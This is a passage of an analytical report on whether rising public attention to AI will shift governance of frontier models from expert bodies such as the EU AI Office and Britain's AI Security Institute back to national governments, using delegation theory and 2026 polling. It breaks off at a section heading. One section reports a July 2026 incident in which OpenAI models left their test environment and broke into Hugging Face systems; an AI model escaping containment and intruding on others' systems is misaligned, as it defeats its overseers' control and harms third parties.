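# Will rising public attention return AI governance from expert bodies to national governments?

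## Frontier AI, expert bodies and what renationalisation means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them. Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test these models, advise on them or, in the European Union, enforce laws that apply to their makers. Political scientists would class several of these as expert bodies, or technocratic agencies, with authority based on specialist knowledge and some protection from day-to-day political control. Central banks, medicines regulators and competition authorities are familiar examples.

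Expert bodies do much of their work while few people are watching. The question is whether rising public attention to AI will return authority over it to national governments. Scholars of European integration and of regulatory agencies have debated the same question for other policies. Some expect power to return to national governments once an issue becomes salient, meaning that the public gives it a lot of attention relative to other issues. Others expect power to stay where it is, or to move to a higher level, with politicians supervising its use more closely. These scholars also study politicisation, a broader term that means high salience together with more actors in the dispute and more polarised positions.

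### Why governments delegate

Delegation is the transfer of decision-making power from elected politicians to another body. Expertise is the obvious reason for it, since few ministers could judge a drug trial or test an AI model for dangerous abilities. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist known for his work on European regulation, thought expertise too weak a reason on its own. Majone (1998) pointed out in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that politicians write tax law in great detail when they want to, and any ministry can hire consultants. The argument from expertise is probably stronger for frontier AI than for most subjects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, and adds that the firms do not fully understand what their models can do. A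 ministry seeking outside advice would find much of the knowledge inside the companies it wants advice about.

Majone found two other explanations more convincing. Delegation saves legislators time, because they find it harder to agree on a text the more it spells out who gains and who loses, and it lets them disguise their responsibility when a policy goes wrong. But neither explains why governments throughout Europe were delegating to independent bodies by the 1990s, when they had seldom done so before.

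Majone's own answer was that governments had come to need credible commitments. An elected government holds power for a few years and cannot bind the next one, so anyone whose plans run past the next election has reason to discount its promises. His main example is the privatised utility. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it cannot use them elsewhere, and ministers can win votes by forcing prices below the network's long-run cost, because nearly every voter is also a customer. Expecting this, the company invests too little. The promise of a fair return becomes believable if a regulator whom ministers cannot easily overrule sets the prices. Some economic historians give the same explanation for why nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking over price-setting from city governments that could not convince investors of their restraint.

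Governments also distrust one another's enforcement. Suppose several governments agree to fine industrial polluters heavily, but each leaves enforcement to its own officials. This arrangement is intergovernmental, meaning that national governments decide together, usually by consensus. Each government has a reason to go easy on domestic firms, and because enforcement involves technical judgement, the others cannot easily tell leniency from an honest reading of the evidence. Supervision by a supranational body, which can bind member states without the consent of each, makes the promise of heavy fines more credible. Majone used this reasoning to explain why European governments gave Brussels more power over the environment than a single market needed. It is also the closer parallel for AI safety, because a state that hosts a leading developer has an obvious reason to interpret a safety test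 generously, and other states would have trouble checking.

Gilardi (2005) found that governments in Europe also set up independent regulators to protect their policies from whoever might replace them in office. They copied one another too, and when they did, a regulator's symbolic value mattered more than the work it did. A body that a government created mainly for its symbolic value will probably have fewer defenders in a dispute.

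Delegation creates a legitimacy problem that public attention can make worse. Majone wrote that politicians can transfer powers to an unelected body but not their own legitimacy. This matters little while nobody objects. But delegation for the sake of commitment is meant to keep certain decisions from the next majority, so a majority that begins to care about those decisions will find the agency in its way. Majone wanted agencies to give reasons, hold hearings and face review by courts, rather than lose their independence. He thought that more politics at the European level was the wrong remedy.

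### The bodies that oversee frontier AI

The EU has the only supranational body with binding powers over frontier developers. Its 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement as a hybrid. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over the rules on general-purpose models. In each member state, a market surveillance authority enforces the rules for most AI systems (a hiring tool, for example, rather than the model underneath it) and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The European AI Board, with one representative per member state, only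 advises and coordinates.

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before and after their release, and by its own count it tested more than 30 of the most advanced in its first two years. It cannot order a company to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator".

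The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department gave it that name in June 2025 and made it the government's point of contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain, often set up with British help. This looks at least partly like the copying that Gilardi described. The OECD lists Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that have one. A network, launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lets these organisations compare methods and run joint tests, but it has no authority over its members or over companies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has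 no such authority either. Its forty experts assess the evidence and report to governments.

Of the bodies on this list, only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, and national market surveillance authorities in the EU can issue binding orders to a frontier developer. The others test or advise.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and not an agency in the sense used in research on delegation, though people often call it one. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it within the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The office follows that department's annual management plan and drew its first officials from the department's existing staff. It investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare decisions, but the Commission takes them. The Commission can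 also revise the decision that determines the office's position, whereas the European Central Bank's independence is guaranteed by an EU treaty that can be changed only if the member states agree unanimously.

*The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) describes how politics can affect the work of specialists in this position. The Commission's competition staff also work inside a directorate-general, and the commissioners vote on their cases as a body. In January 1994 the commissioners allowed a merger of three European tube manufacturers, although the competition commissioner and the Merger Task Force, the staff who handled such cases, had recommended prohibiting it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is also a directorate-general, and even insiders thought its flexible reading of the criteria for joining the euro was political. These cases from the 1990s show that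 specialists inside the Commission can come under political pressure, but not whether commissioners have applied it on AI. Majone also saw that staying inside can give a body more power. Eurostat can draft laws that oblige member states to hand over data, while the separate European Environment Agency, which depends almost wholly on national data, cannot. The AI Office similarly has broad powers but little protection from political pressure.

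### Two changes of authority

A return of power "from expert bodies to national governments" combines two changes. Renationalisation is the return of authority from a supranational or international body to individual states, in law or in practice. De-delegation is the return of delegated power from an expert body to elected politicians, at any level of government. Either can happen without the other, so there are four possibilities, with authority held by expert bodies or elected politicians, either within individual states or above them.

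| | Experts decide | Elected politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Supranational level** | The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the euro area | The European Parliament and the Council postpone parts of the AI Act |
| **National level** | Germany's Federal Cartel Office rejects the merger of Daimler-Benz and the aerospace firm MBB | Germany's economics minister overrules the Cartel Office and allows the merger |

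The two German examples come from a single case, recounted by Majone, in which a minister took a decision away from experts but no power moved across a national border. In a more lasting example, *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) reports that several European governments returned energy pricing powers from independent regulators to ministries, to protect domestic companies or avoid unpopular price increases. This is de-delegation, and it is little evidence of whether states want powers back from Brussels.

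The AI Act example counts as supranational here even though the Council consists of national ministers. They can pass such a law by qualified majority, so a government may lose the vote and still have to obey. Elected politicians changed the Act's timetable at EU level in June 2026, when the Parliament and the Council adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other things, the package postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

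Renationalisation could also happen without de-delegation. If the EU moved supervision of frontier models from the AI Office to the 27 member states' market surveillance authorities, officials would still make the decisions, but at national level. They might be more or less independent of politicians than the AI Office is now, depending on how each state had set up its authority. A minister who complains that "Brussels technocrats" control AI could therefore want renationalisation, de-delegation or both.

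Thatcher and colleagues use "politicisation" more narrowly than most scholars of European integration do. They mean a sustained public challenge to a body's legitimacy by officials who have some authority to override, curb or abolish it. A body can therefore attract a great deal of public anger without being politicised in their sense.

### The forms that renationalisation takes

Repeal is the most visible form of renationalisation. The Parliament and the Council would delete the common rules, or the Commission's power to enforce them, and each state would decide for itself. For a law like the AI Act, this takes a formal proposal from the Commission, then a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so it could not go unnoticed. A single state can get much the same result for itself by leaving the organisation, as Britain did with the EU. Thatcher and colleagues point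 out that such an exit leaves the institution intact for the remaining members.

An opt-out is narrower. The other states agree to let one state stay outside a policy that binds them, as Denmark does with the euro. A safeguard clause is narrower still and usually temporary. It lets a government depart from a common rule, under some supervision, on grounds listed in that rule. Governments in the Schengen area use one to bring back passport checks at borders that travellers normally cross without them.

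A carve-out removes a subject from the common arrangement for all states at once, usually in a sub-paragraph that few people outside the field will read. The Digital Omnibus has several. It extended the AI Office's exclusive authority to AI systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, but left certain uses to national authorities. These include law enforcement, border management, the administration of justice and some of the work of financial institutions, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* sets out. The European Union's main stated reason was that particular sectors have specialised supervision. Even so, policing, borders and the courts are close to what scholars call core state powers, the functions most closely tied to sovereignty. The carve-outs returned no authority to the states because they limited a new grant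 of authority to Brussels, but adding them some years after the grant would have been renationalisation.

In non-implementation, the law stays the same but governments don't carry it out. Sometimes they refuse openly, as the French and German governments did when the Commission lifted its ban on exports of British beef. Majone took their refusal as a sign that European regulation was losing credibility. More often, governments simply miss a deadline. The AI Act required every member state to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list contained eight contact points out of 27. That figure is hard to interpret because a state missing from the list may have been slow, short of qualified people or unwilling.

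The least visible form of renationalisation is to deny a body money and staff. Majone observed that European governments were readier to give the Community tasks than the means to perform them. At the start of the single market programme in 1987–88, they refused it a budget of 1.4 percent of the Community's GDP and granted 1.2 percent. Thatcher and colleagues class budget cuts and blocked appointments as "de facto de-delegation", in which politicians leave a body's formal powers intact but prevent it from using them. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by refusing to appoint new members. EU legislators seem to have considered this danger for AI. Article 70 of the AI Act (as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires member states to report every two years on the money and staff of their authorities, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus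 calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, without fixing an amount.

Weakening a supranational body does not by itself strengthen a national one. If the AI Office had too few engineers to examine a frontier model, no national authority could lawfully do so instead, because the Commission's competence over general-purpose models is exclusive. Control would gradually pass to the companies. For the last two forms, a body's decline is therefore poor evidence of renationalisation unless a national authority has taken over its work.

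### Only pooled authority can return

States can take back only authority they have given up, which considerably narrows the question for frontier AI. Kim describes private laboratories building the leading models outside any public framework, before governments had settled what to govern. The American and British institutes are already national, and the network of institutes and the UN panel never received binding powers. An international AI regulator exists only in proposals. The EU is therefore the only place where states have pooled much binding authority over frontier models.

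Even in the EU, member states have pooled only some of their powers over AI. They share a common rulebook, which they cannot rewrite on their own, and the Commission alone enforces the part on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's AI Office has also had competence over AI in the very largest online platforms and search engines, and over some of the systems that companies build on their own models. National authorities have enforced the rest of the rulebook from the beginning.

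National governments can gain power over AI without taking it from anyone. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would consider stronger legal protections against serious AI incidents (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Later that month Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the government had tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The Commons committee, which wants statutory access to models, argued in November that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. If the clause becomes law, Britain will have more national and political control over frontier AI without taking power from any supranational body.

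## How much attention AI gets and how contested it has become

Both predictions about where power goes assume that the public pays attention to the issue. In 2016, Pieter de Wilde, a political scientist who studies disputes over European integration, and two colleagues divided politicisation into salience, a widening circle of actors and audiences, and polarisation. An issue can score high on one component and low on the others. For example, nearly everyone may dislike something without arguing about it, and specialists can argue for years over an issue that no one else has noticed.

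Swen Hutter and Edgar Grande, who study how parties compete over Europe, combine the components in an index:

politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

Because salience multiplies the other two, the index stays near zero for an issue that hardly anyone discusses, however bitterly the few participants disagree.

### How researchers measure the components

The strictest way to measure salience is with an open-ended question. A pollster asks respondents to name the most important problem facing the country, so an issue has to come to mind unprompted and outrank every other issue. Rating questions are less strict, because respondents say how important each issue on a list is to them and can call all of them important. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, falls in between. It asks people to pick up to two issues facing their country from a list, so an issue left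 off the list scores zero.

How important an issue appears in a poll depends heavily on the type of question. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their district's candidates for Congress to talk about, and about 29 percent named an economic issue (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In October, 84 percent told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The gap surely reflects the difference between the questions rather than a tripling of the economy's importance in three months.

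Researchers also count newspaper articles to track attention week by week. For the second component, coders can record whether parties, unions and campaign groups appear in those articles or only ministers and officials. To measure polarisation, researchers use manifestos, press statements or expert judgement to place parties on a scale, then calculate the distance between them. A rougher measure is the gap between the survey answers of rival parties' voters.

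### Why worry about AI is not the same as salience

Americans are worried about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same week, Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

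Respondents to these questions did not have to weigh AI against other issues, so agreeing was easy, and those who agreed may not think about AI again until they are next polled. Pollsters who asked about AI alongside other issues before the 3 November midterm elections, which decided control of Congress, got much lower figures. In the table, the Pew figures come from Daniller and colleagues and most of the rest from EconoTimes. The figure for Gallup's leading issues comes from a Chinese news report, 每经网's *最新民调* (2026).

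| Pollster, dates and sample | What respondents had to say | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 6–12 July, 2,779 registered voters | The one issue candidates should talk about, in their own words | Below 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October, registered voters | Whether an issue was "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data-centre construction) | Economy and healthcare, 50% each |
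| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Whether an issue was among the most important in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

AI's rating of 35 percent is respectable for a subject that pollsters had little reason to list a few years ago, but it is only just over half the figure for the war with Iran (64 percent). Rating questions also make every issue look more important than it is, so Pew's open question better shows how many people had AI at the front of their minds. However, Pew asked it in July, before the campaign had properly begun.

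Surveys from the election seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered to voters. About four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people afterwards what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent, its founder Brent Buchanan said in a webinar described by Mills in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Yet a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

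These results can be reconciled. A voter can have several top issues, but usually only one or two decide their vote, and on a local ballot measure about a data centre, no other issue competes. Many people also see AI and data centres as different subjects. A data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, and it may be built near their homes. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Quinnipiac found 72 percent against having a data centre in their community. YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026) surveyed 3,915 likely voters between 27 and 30 October and found that 52 percent thought new data centres were bad for the country, while 26 percent thought they were good.

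The AI issue that drew the most attention in the United States in late 2026 was where to put data centres, which is mostly a matter for local authorities, state governments and utilities. The expert bodies that test frontier models have no say in it. Anger about data centres could spread to frontier models, since the same companies are involved, but the election surveys are weak evidence that it has.

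### Whether the Hugging Face incident held attention

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the company's test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The event was close to what safety researchers had warned about for years, and it might have turned attention to the models themselves. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that dramatic events often make the public suddenly notice a problem, and that interest then fades as people get bored or see what a solution would cost.

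Polls show no clear jump in worry about the pace of AI after the incident. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 9–11 May, 71 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. AP-NORC's figure in late September, two months after the incident, was 64 percent. The two pollsters used different samples and wording, so the lower figure is weak evidence that worry fell, but a large and lasting rise would probably still have shown up.

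Changes in salience are harder to judge because the ratings in the table all date from October and have no equivalent from the spring. The campaign gives some indication. By 26 August, a few weeks after the incident, PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) was describing opposition to data centres as a possible defining issue in some races. In October, however, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of models escaping human control was becoming a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. The incident may have contributed to that, but any effect probably lasted longer among people who already followed AI than among voters at large. A weekly count of news stories from June to November would be a better test than any of these polls.

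### Who has joined the dispute

More actors have joined the dispute in the United States, and this is the component with the clearest evidence. Until recently, arguments about frontier AI mostly involved companies, researchers, a few campaign groups and the officials who dealt with them. In 2026, candidates for high office also took positions. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. The industry's supporters set up well-funded super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that they struggled to turn the money into victories. Climate campaigners also joined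 the dispute, and residents in dozens of places voted on whether to limit development.

Earlier fights over a moratorium on AI regulation had already brought in people with little else in common. In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on AI politics, Leicht lists artists in Nashville and believers in AI catastrophe among the moratorium's opponents. They agreed on stopping it, but Leicht writes that the coalition began to divide once the debate turned to what the law should be.

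Many of these newcomers care about land, power bills or jobs. They have widened the dispute over AI, but few have an opinion on how a public institute should test a frontier model before release.

### Whether AI divides the parties

Americans mostly do not connect AI with either party. In July, Pew asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on twelve areas of policy. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. The next highest share for neither was 33 percent, on the budget deficit. On abortion, which the parties have fought over for decades, it was 24 percent. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. When Fox News (2026) pressed registered voters to choose in April, they split almost evenly, with 51 percent saying Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent saying Republicans, a gap within the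 margin of error.

Democrats did better on the narrower subject of data centres, with a 21-point advantage among voters in battleground areas, according to an exit poll reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The climate campaign group that publicised the poll had an obvious interest in the result.

Voters in both parties lean negative on AI. In the *Annenberg Public Policy Center*'s survey of February and March 2026, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 45 to 13 percent among Democrats and by 38 to 21 percent among Republicans (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). In AP-NORC's data, similar shares of each party care about keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

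There are some signs that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI is widening. In YouGov's late May poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. Some of the increase must come from the change of pollster, but we would also expect it if Republicans were following President Trump, who opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it. The parties' voters also differ on how much priority the government should give to limiting environmental harm and to competing with other countries. If the parties do divide over AI, the split is most likely to start with these two issues.

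### What happens when politicians make AI an issue

AI may not become politicised as soon as politicians try. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They first measured what people knew about AI and automation, what economic effects they expected, and which policies they wanted. They also measured willingness to sign petitions on Change.org, which takes a little more commitment than answering a survey. Respondents knew little, expected harm to jobs and wanted governments to act, and the potential to mobilise them looked considerable.

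The treatments were competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation, and they moved people's policy preferences in the directions the researchers expected. But they also made people less likely to take part in political action and lowered support for the more extreme petitions, so opinion became less polarised. The overall pattern held across the three countries. Battiston and colleagues suggest that a technology with very uncertain effects, and large gains and losses to distribute, may not divide people as earlier economic shocks did. They think this helps explain why politicians have hesitated to campaign on it.

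The midterms complicate that explanation but are compatible with the experiment, even though some politicians were campaigning on AI and winning by the autumn. The experiment dealt with arguments about the economy as a whole, and its results appeared in March 2026, before most of the campaign. A proposed data centre leaves much less uncertainty to put people off, because it has a known location and a public vote or hearing at which to oppose it. A single exposure in a survey also cannot reproduce months of campaigning. The experiment is better evidence about arguments over jobs and growth than about AI arguments in general, and it did not test reactions to an accident or a model that escapes control.

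Leicht expects AI to become a prominent political issue anyway, and argues that its politics will then have little to do with AI. AI affects people indirectly, so voters can't easily tell which changes in their lives it caused. Politicians who take up the subject attach it to whatever they already campaign on. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporate power, advocates a pause in AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, an opponent of the large technology firms, criticizes the AI laboratories. Support for regulation then depends on how strongly people feel the older grievance and how well AI's link to it holds. A rise in unemployment from any source could bring demands for action on AI even if the models were no more dangerous than before.

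Leicht uses this to advise on which issues to publicise. Redistribution on the scale needed to compensate people for lost jobs will not pass without public pressure. Frontier safety rules and international treaties need to be precise, and an approximate version may be worse than none, so their supporters should settle as much as they can before the public takes notice.

Voters' comments to campaign advisers in 2026 fit the first half of the argument rather well. Andrew Mamo, who worked with Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a webinar that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connected their mood to an older distrust of social media companies.

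Leicht's advice to keep the subject quiet is more doubtful. Critics reply that it would lead to no rules at all, because companies will spend heavily to prevent regulation. Leicht acknowledges this, but answers that companies would be wise to compromise early because resistance will bring harsher rules later. He may be right, but the super PACs' spending in the midterms suggests that much of the industry preferred to fight. Majone also argues that politicians cannot transfer their own legitimacy to an expert body. Rules that specialists settle in private may be more precise, but they will have few defenders when the public takes notice, as Leicht expects it to.

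### Europe

The European evidence is older and less direct. In the second half of 2025, YouGov surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, most of them European, and English, Posthofen and colleagues report the results in a YouGov research paper. Opinions of AI varied a good deal between countries. In Spain, 37 percent felt positive about AI and 20 percent negative, while Germans were evenly split, the French leaned slightly negative and the British were among the most sceptical. But in every country where YouGov asked, a majority preferred effective regulation, even if it slowed development, to letting companies develop AI freely.

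That is a preference, and like the American majorities for safety standards, it shows little about how high a priority people give the issue. Another question in the YouGov data comes closer to measuring priority. In nine countries, some of them outside Europe, respondents picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. On average, 61 percent chose nuclear war, 14 percent chose the dying out of bees, and 13 percent chose robots or AI. People may care about AI for reasons other than extinction, but these answers do not suggest that the public was preoccupied in 2025 with the risks that frontier regulators study.

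English and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between party support and AI use. Supporters of the German Greens were less hesitant about using AI than other Germans, while supporters of several radical-right parties, including Vox in Spain and Geert Wilders's PVV in the Netherlands, were more likely never to use it. Differences in age explain some of this. Chatbot use is a poor proxy for views on regulation, so the finding is only mild evidence against a party divide.

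Politicians in Brussels showed little sign of disagreement over AI while they were writing the AI Act. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, and CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises their results. The documents mostly presented the actors involved as heroes or beneficiaries, expressed confidence that politics can govern AI, and called for coordinated regulation. These narratives barely changed in four years, even after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which presumably brought the largest rise in attention to AI up to that time. Public interest in a subject can therefore surge without much changing how an institution discusses it. However, official documents tend to smooth over disagreement, and the study ends before the dispute over postponing parts of the Act.

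National newspapers are a better place to look for conflict. In *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act*, Crum examines how four of them covered the making of the law: the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany, *Le Figaro* in France, *NRC* in the Netherlands and *The Irish Times*. Crum compares how much attention each newspaper gave the Act, which concerns and actors appeared, and how the conflict was framed. Crum also tests two possible explanations for the differences, the economic weight of AI in each country and whether the country already had national regulators for digital technology.

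Crum also asks whether the papers framed AI regulation as Europe against an outside rival or as a choice between the competing interests of EU citizens. This bears directly on renationalisation because, if Leicht is right that voters will attach AI to grievances they already have, it matters which grievance they choose. Europeans who see AI as a matter of dependence on American companies have a reason to want a strong authority in Brussels, while those who see AI regulation as more Brussels rules that hurt jobs or firms at home have a reason to want powers returned to their national governments.

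### How politicised AI is

In the United States, salience is moderate for data centres and low for the safety of frontier models. The number of actors has grown quickly and is now high. Polarisation between the parties is low for an issue with this much campaign money behind it, though it may have begun to rise during 2026. By Hutter and Grande's formula, data centres are a politicised issue in many American localities, while oversight of frontier models is much less politicised.

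In Europe, public attention to AI was probably low in 2025, and no equally good evidence shows a change since then. Fewer kinds of people and groups seem to be involved than in America, where candidates and local voters have joined in, but this is the least certain of the European judgements. Polarisation over AI appears low among voters and in the European Parliament's documents.

The public is therefore more engaged in the country that has no authority over AI to take back, because it never gave any to a supranational body. EU member states have pooled such authority, and their citizens want AI regulated but have so far argued little about who should do it.

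## The argument that attention moves power to national governments

For about three decades, most Europeans accepted European integration without much thought, and their governments could make deals in Brussels without fearing they would lose the next election. Political scientists called this the "permissive consensus". In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued that a "constraining dissensus" had replaced it. Europe had become an issue in elections and referendums, the preferences of voters and parties had become decisive, and national identity was central to the dispute. The clearest sign came in 2005, when French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution.

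Postfunctionalism takes its name from a contrast with older theories. Neofunctionalists think that integration in one policy area creates problems that governments then solve with more integration. Liberal intergovernmentalists think that governments bargain for their countries' economic interests, chiefly those of firms. Both theories assume that everyone seeks gains and that disagreement can at worst produce deadlock. Postfunctionalists doubt that the results will always be functional, because people also care about who they are and who governs them. Hooghe and Marks therefore include disintegration among the possible outcomes in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (2019).

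They describe the process in three steps. First, interdependence between countries creates pressure to make decisions at a level that existing institutions don't match. The dispute over what to do then either stays among leaders, officials and interest groups or enters mass politics, depending on the stakes and on whether someone manages to politicise it. If it enters mass politics, parties can mobilise national identity against integration.

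A constraint is not a reversal, however. Voters may stop governments from giving Brussels any new powers and still leave it all the powers it has. To get from public attention to a return of power, the argument needs five premises:

1. The public pays attention to the issue.
2. People care who makes the decisions, and not only what the decisions are.
3. They prefer their own government to make them.
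4. Politicians gain by taking power back.
5. Taking it back is legally and practically feasible.

Modest doubts about each premise add up. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%.

### 1. The public pays attention

In an influential 2011 book, the Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*). When few people are watching, politicians leave technical subjects to committees of experts, many of whom work for companies or owe their seats to them. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. It ends when journalists take up the subject and politicians start to think that voters care about it. Frontier AI was a good candidate for quiet politics because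 AI companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge.

Companies do not always lose once an issue draws public attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, points to Switzerland, where business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on inheritance tax, after its associations persuaded the press and the public that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms.

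Culpepper also gives the main reason to doubt this premise. People can follow only a few issues at a time, so voters discipline governments on only a handful of subjects. In late 2026, those subjects included data centres in parts of the United States, but not the testing of frontier models. But governments also respond to attention that they expect. A minister who thinks that one serious accident would draw widespread attention to AI has a reason to act before it happens.

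The more serious gap is that Culpepper explains a contest between companies and elected politicians without specifying the level of government at which those politicians serve. An issue that attracts public attention could go to the European Parliament as easily as to a national one. Attention by itself therefore leads at most to de-delegation, the return of power from expert bodies to elected politicians.

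### 2. People care who makes the decisions

People care more about who makes decisions on some subjects than on others. Many would object if a foreign government commanded their army, for example, though few mind which office approves the plug on a toaster. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2015), in *More integration, less federation*, count defence among what they call core state powers. They trace these powers to three resources that early modern rulers brought under national control: armed force, public money, and an administration able to enforce the law. Their modern list also includes money and fiscal affairs, foreign policy, migration, citizenship and internal security.

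Some rules for frontier AI, such as those on how a developer tests and documents a model, resemble ordinary product regulation. But a model that can break into computer systems, or that armies and police forces rely on, is much closer to a core state power, and frontier AI will fit that description better as models become more capable. The Digital Omnibus's carve-outs for policing and borders follow a similar division.

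Yet sensitivity about sovereignty has not kept the EU from gaining authority over core state powers. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs scored the EU's formal authority in each policy area from 0, for no coordination, to 5, for full centralisation. They found that by the 2010s decisions on core state powers were on average as supranational as decisions on the market had been in the 1990s. Sovereignty affected the form of integration more than its extent. Some states obtained opt-outs, which are very rare in market policy. The EU also mostly regulated how governments used their own police, budgets and officials, and acquired few of its own.

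Michael Zürn objects to the premise because people who pay attention to an international body may want it to do more. In *Politicization compared*, Zürn (2019) distinguishes resistance to international institutions from their "utilisation". Nationalist parties resist these institutions, while Greenpeace uses them by calling for stronger measures. Lobbyists also use them when they see that the World Trade Organization now matters more than national tariff policy. Both responses grow as a body gains authority, because a body without authority is not worth opposing or lobbying. Zürn concludes that politicisation creates a critical juncture, after which global governance may decline or deepen.

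He also cites 2016 work by Christian Rauh, which found that high politicisation can make the EU's supranational institutions more responsive. The Commission could respond to public alarm about an AI model by enforcing the AI Act more strictly. That would give voters who only wanted a different decision what they wanted, without moving power to national governments. The experts in the AI Office might lose some independence, since responding to the public is a political job.

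Responsiveness will not satisfy people who think that Brussels should not decide at all. Zürn observes that supporters of international authority can work at every level, while its opponents are often confined to national politics. This may give the opponents' views extra weight, because a return of power would have to begin in national politics, where elections determine which governments negotiate EU treaties and vote in the Council.

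### 3. People prefer their own government to decide

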